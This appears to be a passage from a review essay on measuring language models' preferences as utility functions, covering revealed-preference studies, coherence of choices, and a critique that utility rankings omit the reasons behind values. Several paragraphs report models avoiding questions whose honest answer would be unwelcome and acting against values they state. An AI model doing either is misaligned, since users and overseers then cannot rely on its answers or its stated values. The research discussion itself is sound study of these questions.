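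Other behaviour may follow the rankings more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' result on open-ended questions, since advising and choosing are more like the original comparisons than translating is.

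In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked, so each choice had at least one real consequence. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For tasks of equal length, they were more inclined to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all favoured questions designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

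Models had written the favoured questions, and people had written the others. Models also preferred well-written questions, so writing quality may explain part of the difference.

Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, as they did in the choices between described outcomes. But several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues left those models out, the trend weakened for the questions and was no longer statistically significant for a set of occupational tasks. They prefer the full results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues instead average out such biases and count them as indifference. The two procedures can produce very different coherence scores for the same model.

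Wang and colleagues also review studies that compare what models say with what they do. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state nearly identical values but often act against them. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences. Gu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to general moral questions with their answers about specific cases, such as a trolley heading for five people. Wang and colleagues object that the specific cases were hypothetical too, so a mismatch would show that models' answers depend on the description, not that models act differently from what they say.

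### What the numbers leave out

Even a utility function that passed every test would not explain why an agent prefers what it does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they argue that modelling human values as preferences misses the "thick" content of those values. A thick concept, such as cruelty or generosity, both describes and evaluates. People use such concepts to reach their preferences, and they may have no common scale on which to weigh one concept against another. A utility function assumes that the resulting preferences form an order, and it represents only that order.

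Leaving out the reasons for a preference can affect predictions. Suppose Petra and Quentin both rank writing an honest reference above writing a flattering one, Petra because she cares about honesty and Quentin because he is afraid that someone will check. The same utility function fits both of them until they face a case in which nobody can check. A modeller could then divide the outcomes into those with and without a risk of discovery, but would have to know something about Quentin's reasons to think of doing so.

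The choices show some of the structure behind the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues gave models scenarios in which one state made a good result more likely. The more capable the model, the more the utility of that state reflected the outcomes it was likely to lead to. The pattern broke down when they replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Some outcomes therefore get their utility as means to others, but we can't tell from this which concepts make the final results good or bad.

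The best defence of utility functions here is that they can be useful without being complete. Tim writes in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* that one reason to study models' values is to predict behaviour in untested situations, including ones where a model has gained much more autonomy. A fitted utility function already predicts thousands of choices that researchers did not use to fit it, which a list of thick concepts would not do by itself.

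However, those are new pairs of familiar outcomes under a familiar prompt. Predicting what an autonomous model will do is a much larger extrapolation, and the results on writing tasks and incentives give little reason to trust the same fitted utilities there. Someone who wants to know how a model will trade off lives and money in news articles would do better to fit its choices in that setting, then check the predictions against articles it writes.
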